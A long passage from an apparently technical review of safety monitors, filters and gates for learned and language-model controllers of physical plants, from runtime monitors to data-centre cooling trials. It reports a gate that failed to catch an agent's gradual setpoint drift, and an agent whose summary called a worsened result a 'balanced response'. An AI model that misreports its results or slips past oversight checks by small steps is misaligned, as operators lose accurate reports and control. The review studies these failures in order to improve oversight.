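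The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still recover. In the earlier runaway example, where the deviation grows by 20% per interval, a fallback that can push back by one unit per interval recovers only from deviations below 5. But a faulty agent may push one unit the wrong way before the monitor acts, which turns a deviation of $x$ into $1.2x+1$. Since $1.2\times3.33+1=5$, the monitor must take over before the deviation reaches 3.33. If it checks only every second interval, the threshold falls to 1.94.

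Simplex requires no proof about the agent, because the threshold assumes the worst possible behaviour from it. In this calculation, that assumption keeps the agent out of a third or more of the range in which the plant was recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes choosing among several fallback controllers according to conditions, to regain some of that range. Its tests included a physical mobile robot that followed a path. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a controller trained by imitation. One reason the paper gives for using Simplex instead of safety filters is that filters that solve an optimisation problem at each step can make the action chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

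Simplex relies on the monitor's measurements, and false readings can trigger a harmful handover, as they did at AWS. A monitor that reads the same sensor as the agent will also miss any fault in that sensor. The switching rule is specific to the plant, so an engineer must design a new one for each installation.

### SafeOpt

Filters can check an action because a model can predict its effects. An agent that tunes gains often has no model to predict how a setting will perform, so it has to run the loop with that setting to find out. Bayesian optimisation chooses each new trial using a statistical model fitted to the earlier ones. The model estimates the result of each untried setting and how uncertain that estimate is. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries a setting only if its estimated worst case is acceptable.

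Suppose a room may overshoot its target temperature by at most 2 °C. At a heater gain of 600 watts per degree, the model predicts an overshoot of 1.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. If SafeOpt adds two standard deviations to the prediction, the estimated worst case is 1.8 °C, so it may try the setting. At 700 watts per degree, the predicted overshoot is 1.5 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The estimated worst case is then 2.3 °C, which exceeds the limit, so SafeOpt may not try that setting yet. If the trial at 600 matches the prediction and reduces the standard deviation at 700 to 0.2 °C, the estimated worst case at 700 falls to 1.9 °C and the setting becomes available. The search spreads outwards this way from at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe.

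With a correctly calculated allowance, SafeOpt guarantees with high probability that no trial breaks the limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the calculated allowance with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which removes the guarantee. With an allowance of two standard deviations, a setting that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, even if the statistical model is exactly right. Over 50 independent trials of such settings, the chance of at least one violation is 68%.

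The correct allowance depends on a mathematical measure of how irregular the unknown performance curve is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound this measure from what they know about a plant. In their numerical experiments, wrong bounds led to significant violations.

A proposed version of the method needs only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. For example, suppose the overshoot measures 1.2 °C at a gain of 600 watts per degree, the measurement is accurate to 0.1 °C, and the overshoot rises by at most 0.005 °C for each extra watt per degree. The gain can then be raised to 740 without the overshoot exceeding 2 °C. An engineer can judge whether the assumed slope and measurement error are plausible, but if the true slope is steeper, the method does not detect it.

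SafeOpt and its variants have a longer record on robots and other hardware than on industrial plants. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists tests of these methods on quadcopters, motor drives, a pendulum and legged robots. Of the 110 papers it reviews that used Bayesian optimisation to tune real hardware, only 11 concerned industrial or process systems, and 57 used the basic method without safety constraints or other extensions. One team that tuned an autonomous racing car reported safety violations caused by wrong parameters in its statistical model.

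Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, tested the method on a Siemens simulation of a room, using weather data measured in the Swiss town of Zug. Their program chose new proportional and integral gains once a day, taking account of the outdoor temperature. It had to stay within limits on how long the room took to warm up, how far the temperature overshot and how much the valve moved. Over one simulated heating season, it cut a combined measure of discomfort, valve wear and energy use by 32% compared with the existing settings.

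At one trial a day, there was time for fewer than 150 trials in the season. Fiducioso and colleagues found SafeOpt's exploration method too slow for that, so they replaced it with a greedier one and kept the safety check. They describe their method as provably safe, but they fixed the allowance at two standard deviations because that worked best in their simulations, which is the shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues criticise.

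For some plants, banning every violation is stricter than necessary. *VABO* (2021) gives the example of vapour-compression cooling, where small, short violations are acceptable but large ones are not. Its method allows limited violations so that tuning is faster. This is suitable when a room might become slightly too warm for an hour, but not when a gain could destabilise the loop.

### When the plant differs from the model

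These methods guarantee a limit only in the model of the plant, so a small modelling error can let the real plant exceed it. Suppose the room with the 27 °C limit warms by 0.1 °C more per step than the filter predicts, and the agent always asks for as much warming as the filter allows. The margin then settles where $b=0.75b-0.1$, which gives $b=-0.4$ and a temperature of 27.4 °C. An error of $w$ per step can push the temperature past the limit by up to $w/\alpha$. With a more cautious filter with $\alpha=0.1$, the room would approach the limit more slowly but could eventually exceed it by 1 °C.

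Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor departures from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. The filter's search may find no safe plan, and the previous plan may no longer lead where the model predicted. They add a second search that always has a solution because it penalises violations of the safety limits instead of forbidding them. This search steers the plant back to states from which safe plans exist, which makes violations temporary but does not prevent them. They demonstrated the method in numerical examples.

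Robust methods allow in advance for the worst possible prediction error. If the filter assumes that every prediction may be 0.1 °C too low, it allows a predicted temperature of at most 25.4 °C after a step from 25 °C. The real room then stays below 27 °C, or below 26.6 °C if the predictions are exact. The method needs a correct bound on the error, but an overly large bound rules out safe temperatures. With an allowance of 0.5 °C per step and exact predictions, the room can't settle above 25 °C, so two degrees of the permitted range go unused.

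Another approach is to test a setting on many possible plants. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization* (2020) checked controller settings against 750 random scenarios of a temperature-controlled process. It concluded, with near certainty, that the chosen settings would break a limit in at most 3.55% of runs, or about one in 28. This bound applies only if real conditions resemble the scenarios, so it doesn't cover faults left out of them. The same test found violations by other settings that Bayesian optimisation had proposed.

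Adaptive methods update their model of the plant while it runs. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated a car keeping its lane on a road with unknown friction. The program updates its friction estimate and recalculates which actions are safe. Its guarantee covers the expected probability of staying safe given the current estimate, so it is unreliable when that estimate is confident but wrong. The estimate also improves little while the plant runs steadily.

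In the same design, a language model uses the user's instructions to set the safe region and the estimator's starting assumptions. If the model makes a mistake in this step, the filter will enforce the wrong limit, even if it works correctly. Engineers can avoid this by letting the model propose a safe region but keeping a fixed outer limit that it can't edit.

*Q-DASC* (2026) reports that models of buildings are often wrong only under some conditions. It proposes testing the model and correcting it where it fails before relying on the filter. A similar check can continue on a live plant. If a filter assumes an error of at most 0.1 °C per step, the monitor can compare each prediction with the next reading and hand over to the fallback controller when they differ by more than that. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex in a similar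 way, with a learned controller that stays in control only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. The first large error can still do damage before the handover, so the fallback's threshold needs to include a margin for it.

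## How do language-model agents perform when they supervise controllers?

In published experiments, language-model agents have helped most when a controller's settings were wrong for the conditions. They have often made things worse when the best choice was to leave the settings alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, though researchers have also tested agents in laboratories on a servo motor and a pair of small heaters.

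### A motor and two heaters

In *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor*, Arif and Rahim (2025) let language models retune a PID controller while it ran a real motor. The motor had to turn a small disk back and forth between −60° and 60° every 12 seconds, and the PID loop corrected its voltage 500 times a second. o3-mini decided whether the loop needed tuning, and GPT-4.1-mini read the measured overshoot, remaining error and response time and chose new gains. GPT-4.1-mini followed a written tuning procedure in some runs and had only the permitted range of each gain in others.

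Both versions reduced the average error, usually within two minutes. However, tuning began from arbitrary weak gains, and Arif and Rahim did not compare the agent with a classical tuner, so their test shows only that the agent could improve a poor setting. The final proportional gain ranged from 0.125 to 0.80 across the six runs they list. Without the written procedure, the agent failed to produce a final setting in about one in ten runs.

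The agent's own reports need checking against the data. In one run it reduced the steady error to about 0.05 radians, then raised the proportional gain to get a faster response and finished with an error of about 0.21 radians, or 12°. In its summary, the agent called this a "balanced response". It kept the gains within the permitted ranges in every run, but those ranges were part of its instructions. The control software enforced the 8-volt limit on the motor, so that limit would have held even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

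In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had GPT-3.5 directly set the power of two heaters, with no controller underneath, while a fan cooled one of them. The goal was to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target. On the real heaters, the root-mean-square error was 1.26 degrees for GPT-3.5 and 1.14 for a PID controller. In a simulated copy, it was 1.01 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for the PID controller. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the two as performing similarly, which fits the hardware result but not the simulation, where GPT-3.5's error was three times as large. Conditions varied between hardware runs, and the PID controller did much worse on the real heaters than in simulation, which may have hidden part of the difference. A newer model, GPT-4o, did no better than GPT-3.5 in the simulation, with an error of 1.27 degrees.

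On the real heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to choose an action and once took 73 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures in the prompt were out of date when the answer arrived. The model also made physics mistakes. It sometimes ignored heat loss or gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. One of its 30-second forecasts was 3.3 degrees too high.

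A supervisory design avoids some of the problems of direct control because the controller keeps working while the model answers. In a 2026 water-tank study summarised by Shou and colleagues, a language model that controlled the tank directly failed to regulate it. A model that adjusted a PID controller's gains improved the response under normal conditions, but its changes became irregular when a sensor drifted. By contrast, *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) reports that a prompt alone can produce viable direct control, although this is a lower standard than matching a well-tuned PID controller. Versions with access to past data adapted better to new objectives but could be more sensitive to constraints.

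### Tuning simulated plants

For a single loop, a classical tuner is hard to outperform. It switches the input back and forth until the loop oscillates, then calculates the gains from the size and period of the oscillations. Chen and colleagues compared this method with a language model on a simulated chemical reactor. The classical tuner reached an error of 0.106, close to the best possible 0.102. The language model reached 0.162 after 18 trials.

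The result was different for the four connected tanks in the earlier example. This time Chen and colleagues told the model in words how strongly each pump affected each level. The model proposed that one loop should make most of the adjustments and the other only small corrections. Its average score over ten attempts was 16.9 (lower is better), compared with 22.7 for pumps left alone and 29.7 for a model without the description. When a numerical optimiser refined the model's gains, the score fell to 12.0, near the optimum of 11.4. The same optimiser failed in all ten attempts when it started from gains that treated the two loops equally.

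The wording of the description affected the scores, which ranged from 18.6 to 27.1 when the prompt gave the pumps' effects only as a table of numbers. A broader search method found the optimum without the language model, but it needed about 360 trials, while the model found usable gains in 18. Needing fewer trials would be an advantage on a live plant, where each trial puts an untested setting into effect. However, Chen and colleagues ran all their trials in simulation and propose their method for designing controllers, not for adjusting them live.

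Shou and colleagues tested 200 simulated processes, each with deliberately mistuned PID gains. Each model was given the loop's response and had up to eight attempts to make it settle with less than 15% overshoot and 1% final error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 77% of cases (56.5% on the first attempt) and Qwen3.7-Plus in 83% (71% on the first attempt). A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded on the first attempt in 15.5% of cases before special training and 94% after it.

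The small model learned from gains produced by a standard tuning formula. In all four cases that Shou and colleagues describe in detail, that formula gave a lower accumulated error than either large model. However, the formula needs a mathematical model of the process, while the language models worked mainly from the observed response. Shou and colleagues state that their results do not establish that the approach is ready for use in a plant, because the tests left out actuator limits, measurement noise and errors in the process model.

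In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) required an agent's adjustments to a controller to pass a test in simulation before they were applied. In roll-to-roll manufacturing, a long sheet of material passes over motor-driven rollers, and poor control of its tension causes wrinkles and other damage. The agent tuned three types of controller in simulation, chose one and then adjusted its gains according to how the line behaved. To pass the test, each adjustment had to respect the motors' limits, improve performance and still work if the simulation model's parameters were somewhat wrong.

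Two rounds of adjustment cut the tension error of the agent's controller from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a model predictive control (MPC) baseline. In a second test, in which the line sped up tenfold, three rounds cut the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for MPC. Before these adjustments, the agent's controller did worse than MPC in both tests. The comparison would have been fairer if the MPC had been retuned in the same way, but the paper describes no such retuning.

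The "real" production line in these tests was a second simulation, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale system. Li and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. They deliberately made the checking model inaccurate, with some parameters off by as much as 50%, and the changes that passed the check still improved the simulated line. This suggests that an imperfect model can be useful for checking. They do not report how many changes the check rejected, so there is little evidence of how well it catches bad ones.

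An agent can also help people tune a controller. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) propose a system for pharmaceutical manufacturing in which a language model translates an operator's request, such as "avoid overshoot", into MPC settings.

### Setting targets for a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026) ran the most detailed test of a supervisory agent, described in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that most of the lighter component leaves at the top and most of the heavier one at the bottom. Rosenthal simulated Column A, a standard test case. Its top product should contain 99% of the light component and its bottom product only 1%.

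The controllers adjust the liquid returned to the top of the column and the vapour boiled up from the bottom. These two flows are strongly coupled, so if a second controller holds the bottom purity constant, a change in the returned liquid affects the top purity only about one thirty-sixth as much as it otherwise would.

Rosenthal compared PID control, MPC, an agent that set the targets for the MPC, and the same agent with a safety gate. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Every five minutes, ordinary software sent the model the current purities, flows and accumulated error, and the model returned a target for each product and a short reason. Fixed rules checked that the targets were physically possible, and the model had up to two chances to correct them. If it failed, the previous targets stayed in force. Separate software limited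 how fast the targets could move. Each run lasted one simulated hour, or 12 decisions, and Rosenthal repeated each condition ten times.

The main tests covered 16 operating points, which differed from normal conditions in the flow and composition of the feed. In one task, the column had to reach its target from flow settings meant for normal conditions. In the other, it began on target and had to stay there after a sudden change in the feed. The score was the accumulated error, which grows with the size and duration of a purity error. Rosenthal compared the 95th-percentile scores, which only the worst 5% of results exceeded.

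The agent was better than MPC at reaching targets, with an error of 58.6 against 162.1. Its error was about ten times MPC's when handling disturbances, at 3.90 against 0.38.

In the first task, the agent worked through the same MPC as the baseline, so it could do better only by choosing different targets. Rosenthal argues that the MPC's simplified model of the column becomes unreliable under these conditions, and that the agent can respond by changing its plan. An MPC with a nonlinear model, or one that changes its settings with the operating conditions, might do as well without an agent, but Rosenthal tested neither. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs on this task failed. If the error figures exclude those runs, they overstate the agent's performance.

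When a disturbance hits, the original target is still correct, so the agent usually does best to repeat it. The table gives the accumulated error at the normal operating point, with medians for the two agent columns.

| Sudden change in feed | PID alone | MPC alone | Agent over MPC | Agent over PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
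| Light component up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Light component down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

The agent improved on MPC in one of the four cases. When it supervised PID controllers instead, it made the error about two to eight times larger in every case. A plant without MPC would have to use an agent this way. Rosenthal recommends keeping MPC for disturbances and calling on an agent, with a gate, only when the column needs a new plan, but nobody has yet tested that combination.

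### A target that followed the plant

The agent's worst failures at handling disturbances came from repeatedly resetting its purity target to match a product that had already worsened. At the worst operating point, the feed flow was already high and then rose by another 20%. This disturbed the bottom product, and in six of ten runs the agent took the worse purity as its new target. The MPC then steered the product towards that target, the purity slipped further, and the agent moved the target again. In one run, the light component made up 69% of the bottom product instead of the intended 1%. The same cycle affected the top product in five of ten runs at another operating point.

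This is positive feedback through the setpoint. Each change looked small, and the MPC followed its instructions correctly throughout. The other four runs at the worst point used the same model, prompt and disturbance, but held the original target and had small errors. A single test run at that point would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

### How the gate works

Rosenthal's gate checks each proposal in a simulation before the controllers receive it:

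1. The gate copies the current state of the column.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets. The controllers in the copy work normally, and the feed stays as it is at that moment.
3. It tests the simulated result against nine constraints. They cover the purity of both products, the liquid levels at both ends of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the limits of the equipment.
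4. If every constraint holds, the gate passes the proposal to the controllers. If any constraint fails, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted and records the rejected proposal, the constraint that failed and the margin on all nine.

The gate also blocks a proposal if the simulation fails. The gate contains no language model, so an engineer can repeat any decision exactly. Unlike a predictive safety filter, it tests only one scenario, in which the targets stay the same for half an hour.

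At the worst operating point, the gate blocked 23 of 120 proposals and cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77. At the second point where the target had drifted, the 95th percentile fell from 9.5 to 0.60. The gate prevented the extreme failures, but the column still performed somewhat worse than it typically does under MPC without an agent.

These results are close to a best case for the gate. The column was simulated, so the gate's copy of it predicted its behaviour exactly unless the feed changed again. On a real column, errors in the gate's model would make it admit some harmful proposals and block some safe ones.

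### What the gate missed

The gate did not detect the start of the drift, because each early proposal was safe on its own. For example, the agent might move the bottom target from 1% to 1.5%, then 2%, then 2.5%, when the safety limit is 3%. Each target would keep the column within the limit for the next 30 minutes, so the gate admits all of them. If the agent then proposes 3.1%, the gate blocks the change and returns the target to 2.5%, which is still far from the original 1%.

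The gate stopped the drift but could not reverse it. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the target before the hour ended. A limit on the distance from the operator's original target would have caught the drift earlier, but it would also restrict the agent in the conditions where changing the target had helped.

The gate also sometimes prevented a recovery. In the first evaluation, 7 of its 48 blocks at the two drifting operating points rejected the agent's attempt to return to the original target, because the simulation predicted physically impossible flows. None of the 47 blocks did this when Rosenthal repeated the test, so it may be uncommon.

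Most of the blocks had a different cause. The target for the top product and the gate's upper safety limit were both 99%. After several kinds of disturbance, the MPC settled 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the target, which was enough for the gate to reject even a proposal to keep the original target. Rosenthal had already added a tiny tolerance partway through the evaluation, because rounding errors had made the gate reject a column that was exactly on target.

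At one operating point with a low feed flow, all 50 runs with the gate in place ended at the first decision. The agent correctly proposed the original target, but the gate rejected it because the simulated purity passed the limit within six seconds. The gate had no earlier accepted target to use, so the rules of the experiment ended the run. The column had not become dangerous, and without the gate this was one of the best-behaved operating points. On a working plant, the obvious alternative would be to leave the existing targets in place and call an operator.

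Over 250 runs, the gate blocked 590 proposals, and 534 of those blocks occurred because the target lay on the limit. Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the original target | 318 |
| Replaced the original target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no accepted target | 51 |

At least 262 of the 318 useful corrections must therefore have come from the target lying on the limit, because 534 and 318 add up to 262 more than 590. Rosenthal had expected the gate to do almost nothing at the normal operating point. But in three of the five test conditions there, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, which left the agent with no influence after its first decision. The error was the same or lower, mainly because the gate kept the agent from acting. For example, the gate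 reduced the median error after a 20% drop in feed flow from 0.198 to 0.061.

Rosenthal first suggests setting the target slightly inside the safety limit. A target of 98.9% would leave room for the overshoots in these tests and should prevent most of the unnecessary blocks, but it would probably also let through many of the off-target proposals that the gate had stopped by accident. Rosenthal also suggests judging a brief overshoot at the first decision more leniently and choosing a better substitute than the last accepted target. Rosenthal has not tested any of these changes.

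The study also reports that the gate caught 100% of unsafe proposals, but Rosenthal warns against treating this as a success. The test defined "unsafe" by the gate's own simulation and constraints, so the figure confirms only that the records were consistent. It excludes the early steps of the drift, which the gate classified as safe.

### One more line in the prompt

The agent's original instruction was to minimise the accumulated error, but the prompt did not define that error. The agent could take this to mean either holding the operator's target or keeping the target close to the plant. Rosenthal added one line that resolved the ambiguity and repeated the test without the gate, ten times at each of three operating points.

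At the worst operating point, the share of runs that drifted fell from six in ten to none, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.13, lower than the 0.49 the gate had achieved with the original prompt. At the second point, the share that drifted fell from five in ten to none. At the third, where no runs had drifted, the error also fell slightly.

This was a small test with one model and one type of disturbance. Even if the ten runs were independent, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The prompt change also fixed a problem that Rosenthal had already found and understood. A gate can limit the damage from unanticipated problems if they break one of its constraints.

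### Other models

Rosenthal repeated the main experiment with Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. Of 1,600 runs, 914 failed. The model completed 653 of the 800 disturbance runs, and its error was 1.7 to 2 times that of MPC. This supports the finding that MPC handles disturbances better, but the difference was much smaller than the factor of ten for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The advantage in reaching new targets remains unconfirmed. Nemotron-3-Super completed only 33 of 800 runs on that task. Its error in those runs was about a third of MPC's, but those runs may have been the easiest. The two models also ran with different settings for randomness and reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the models themselves. Two further models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2, could not keep to the required output format in any trial run.

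*OperAItor* (2026) tested four models on a different use, recovering from faults in a simulated chemical plant, in 500 runs. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With GPT-5 nano, a small model that could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted, it stopped in nine when the only check on the model's commands was whether the plant could carry them out. These results fit Rosenthal's first task, because the existing settings were failing and a change could help more. The comparison is with no agent, so it does not show whether GPT-5 nano would do better than a trained operator.

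One of the *OperAItor* designs used a language model to judge each proposed action. The plant stopped in 11 of 20 scenarios with this check, compared with nine without it. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the judge made the plant safer.

Most of these experiments used models that were small, cheap or easy to run locally, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. A stronger model might make fewer physics mistakes but could still misread an ambiguous instruction, and if it took longer to answer, it would act on older measurements. The prompt and gate also need testing on other plants, since Rosenthal's results come from one simulated column whose target happened to lie exactly on a safety limit.

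## How did cooling plants move from AI advice to AI control?

AI systems have supervised real cooling plants for years. These systems use purpose-built neural networks, so they are weak evidence of how a language model would perform, but they show how operators can hand over authority in steps. Google's data centres are the clearest example.

In 2016 Google's AI gave advice and operators carried it out. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

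In a test at a live data centre, PUE dropped when engineers turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would lower total energy use by about 1.6%. Comparing the same plant with and without the advice is a sound method, but the published graph covers only one day.

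By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) attribute the change to the operators, who had learned useful practices from the AI's advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. The new system read thousands of sensors and chose new actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent two minutes on each decision would need almost ten hours a day.

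### Google's safeguards

The AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded the low-confidence ones. This protects against unfamiliar conditions, but not against cases where the model assigns high confidence to a bad action.

The cloud software checked the chosen actions against limits written by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked the actions against a separate set of limits before applying them. The local check still works if the cloud software has a bug, though neither check can catch a mistake that appears in both sets of limits.

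Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the plant could handle. Google accepted smaller savings as a result, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state and handed over control gradually. Suppose the AI has set the chilled water to 9 °C and the conventional rules would set it to 6 °C. Lowering the setting by three degrees at once could make several chillers start together. Lowering it by half a degree every five minutes would avoid this and take 25 to 30 minutes.

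Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then took over. This exit is useful only if the conventional controller still works and staff still know how to run the plant with it. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators used this exit or how often the other safeguards intervened.

Google reported a 12% improvement in energy use per unit of cooling when direct control began, and around 30% nine months later. The baseline was the plants' performance before AI control, so better equipment or favourable weather could account for part of the gain. Google credits the growth in training data from about 12 million examples to over 80 million, but the fact that both rose over the same months does not alone show that more data caused the gain. The 30% is not a decline from the 40% of 2016, because the two figures use different measures and sites.

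### Trials in two commercial facilities

A later trial had a better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a building controls supplier, to test an agent on two chiller plants. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

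Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the two trials as reinforcement learning, but requires a public primary source before classifying Google's system the same way.

Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps in use. It first generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on the plant conditions covered by 24 other limits. Like SafeOpt, the agent allowed a safety margin for uncertainty, equal to one standard deviation of the ten predictions, and rejected any combination that might break a limit.

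The agent usually picked whichever remaining combination had the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn more about the plant.

The agent and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. It broke the 24 response limits about as often as the existing controller. Engineers had tuned that controller before the trial, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane measured the results.

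### Difficulties on the live plants

The existing controller had kept many settings almost constant, so its records showed little about what would happen if those settings changed. The first models fitted the records well without using those settings at all. All ten networks could have this flaw, and their predictions would then agree, keeping the safety margin small.

Luo and colleagues responded with a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. One test checked whether the model predicted higher energy use when too many chillers ran at low load. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model, which mattered because the agent retrained every day. They also found that the model learned some effects only when they trained it on the agent's own data and excluded the old controller's data, which was about ten times as large.

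The limits needed repeated correction. Facility managers could tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule. Some rules conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the existing controller regularly took, and Trane helped relax them. Relaxing each rule gave the agent more authority without any change to the model.

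Sensors drifted too. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main thermometer used to check the 45 °F limit. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer during routine maintenance, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F and break the limit until the agent adapted.

The agent also handled decisions with lasting effects poorly. A chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used fixed rules, rather than the agent, to choose how many chillers to run.

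### Newer deployments

Meta began a pilot in 2021 in which an agent trained in a simulator set the airflow for a data centre's cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water in one pilot region, and describes a wider rollout. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so the agent could have saved 20% by slowing the fans by only about 7%.

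*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged trial in a commercial data centre in China. The agent set fan speeds and water valves directly, in place of the PID controllers. The operator first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the agent cut the units' energy use relative to the servers' by 14–21% and never exceeded a temperature limit. On a small test rig, two rival learning methods used less energy but exceeded a temperature limit that the researchers had made stricter for the test.

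The savings are less certain than the temperature record. The highest figures compare the agent in October and November with PID control in May. The agent also ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider, which moves some of the work to the chillers. The energy figures don't include the chillers. Zhan and colleagues expected this extra load to be marginal, but the saving was about 5 kW in a room whose servers used about 550 kW, so even a small increase at the chillers would matter.

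A similar error affects many trials of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a controller that ran one quarter of a building during a cold spell. The heating bill for that part fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But the cooler rooms drew heat from the rest of the building, where the bill rose by $1.21, so the whole building saved only $0.62, or 1.5%.

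In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025), Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on field tests. They judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates. In the rest, average cost savings were 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings.

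In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, where it adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump. Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the energy (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), and model predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). A month was too short to tell which was better. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, which probably explains part of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

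Learned controllers can offer benefits besides energy savings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in which a learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller during a two-month cooling season, without using more energy. In simulation, the learned controller had used 29% more energy than an ideal model predictive controller.

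Fewer results come from outside evaluators. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US federal buildings, evaluates products it might buy. GSA (2022) reported whole-building energy savings of 5–11% from software that optimises building systems automatically. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) covers a product that a national laboratory assessed. The product uses AI to predict peaks in electricity demand, and fixed rules then reduce the load in stages. A bad forecast can trigger the rules at the wrong time but cannot cause an action that the rules do not include.

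*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from data-centre deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. It also cites field observations that performance worsened as conditions changed.

### Why slow plants are easier to supervise

A cooling plant gives people time to react because air, water and walls store heat. If the cooling fails to remove $P$ kilowatts, a room that absorbs $C$ kilowatt-hours per degree uses up a margin of $\Delta T$ degrees in about

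$$t=\frac{C\,\Delta T}{P}$$

hours. Take a server room that produces 600 kW of heat, absorbs 20 kWh per degree and is 2 °C below its limit. If a bad setting leaves 10% of the heat in the room, the margin lasts 40 minutes, or eight of the agent's decisions. If all cooling stops, it lasts four minutes, which is less than one decision. Slow dynamics therefore protect against a poor setting but not against an agent that can switch everything off.

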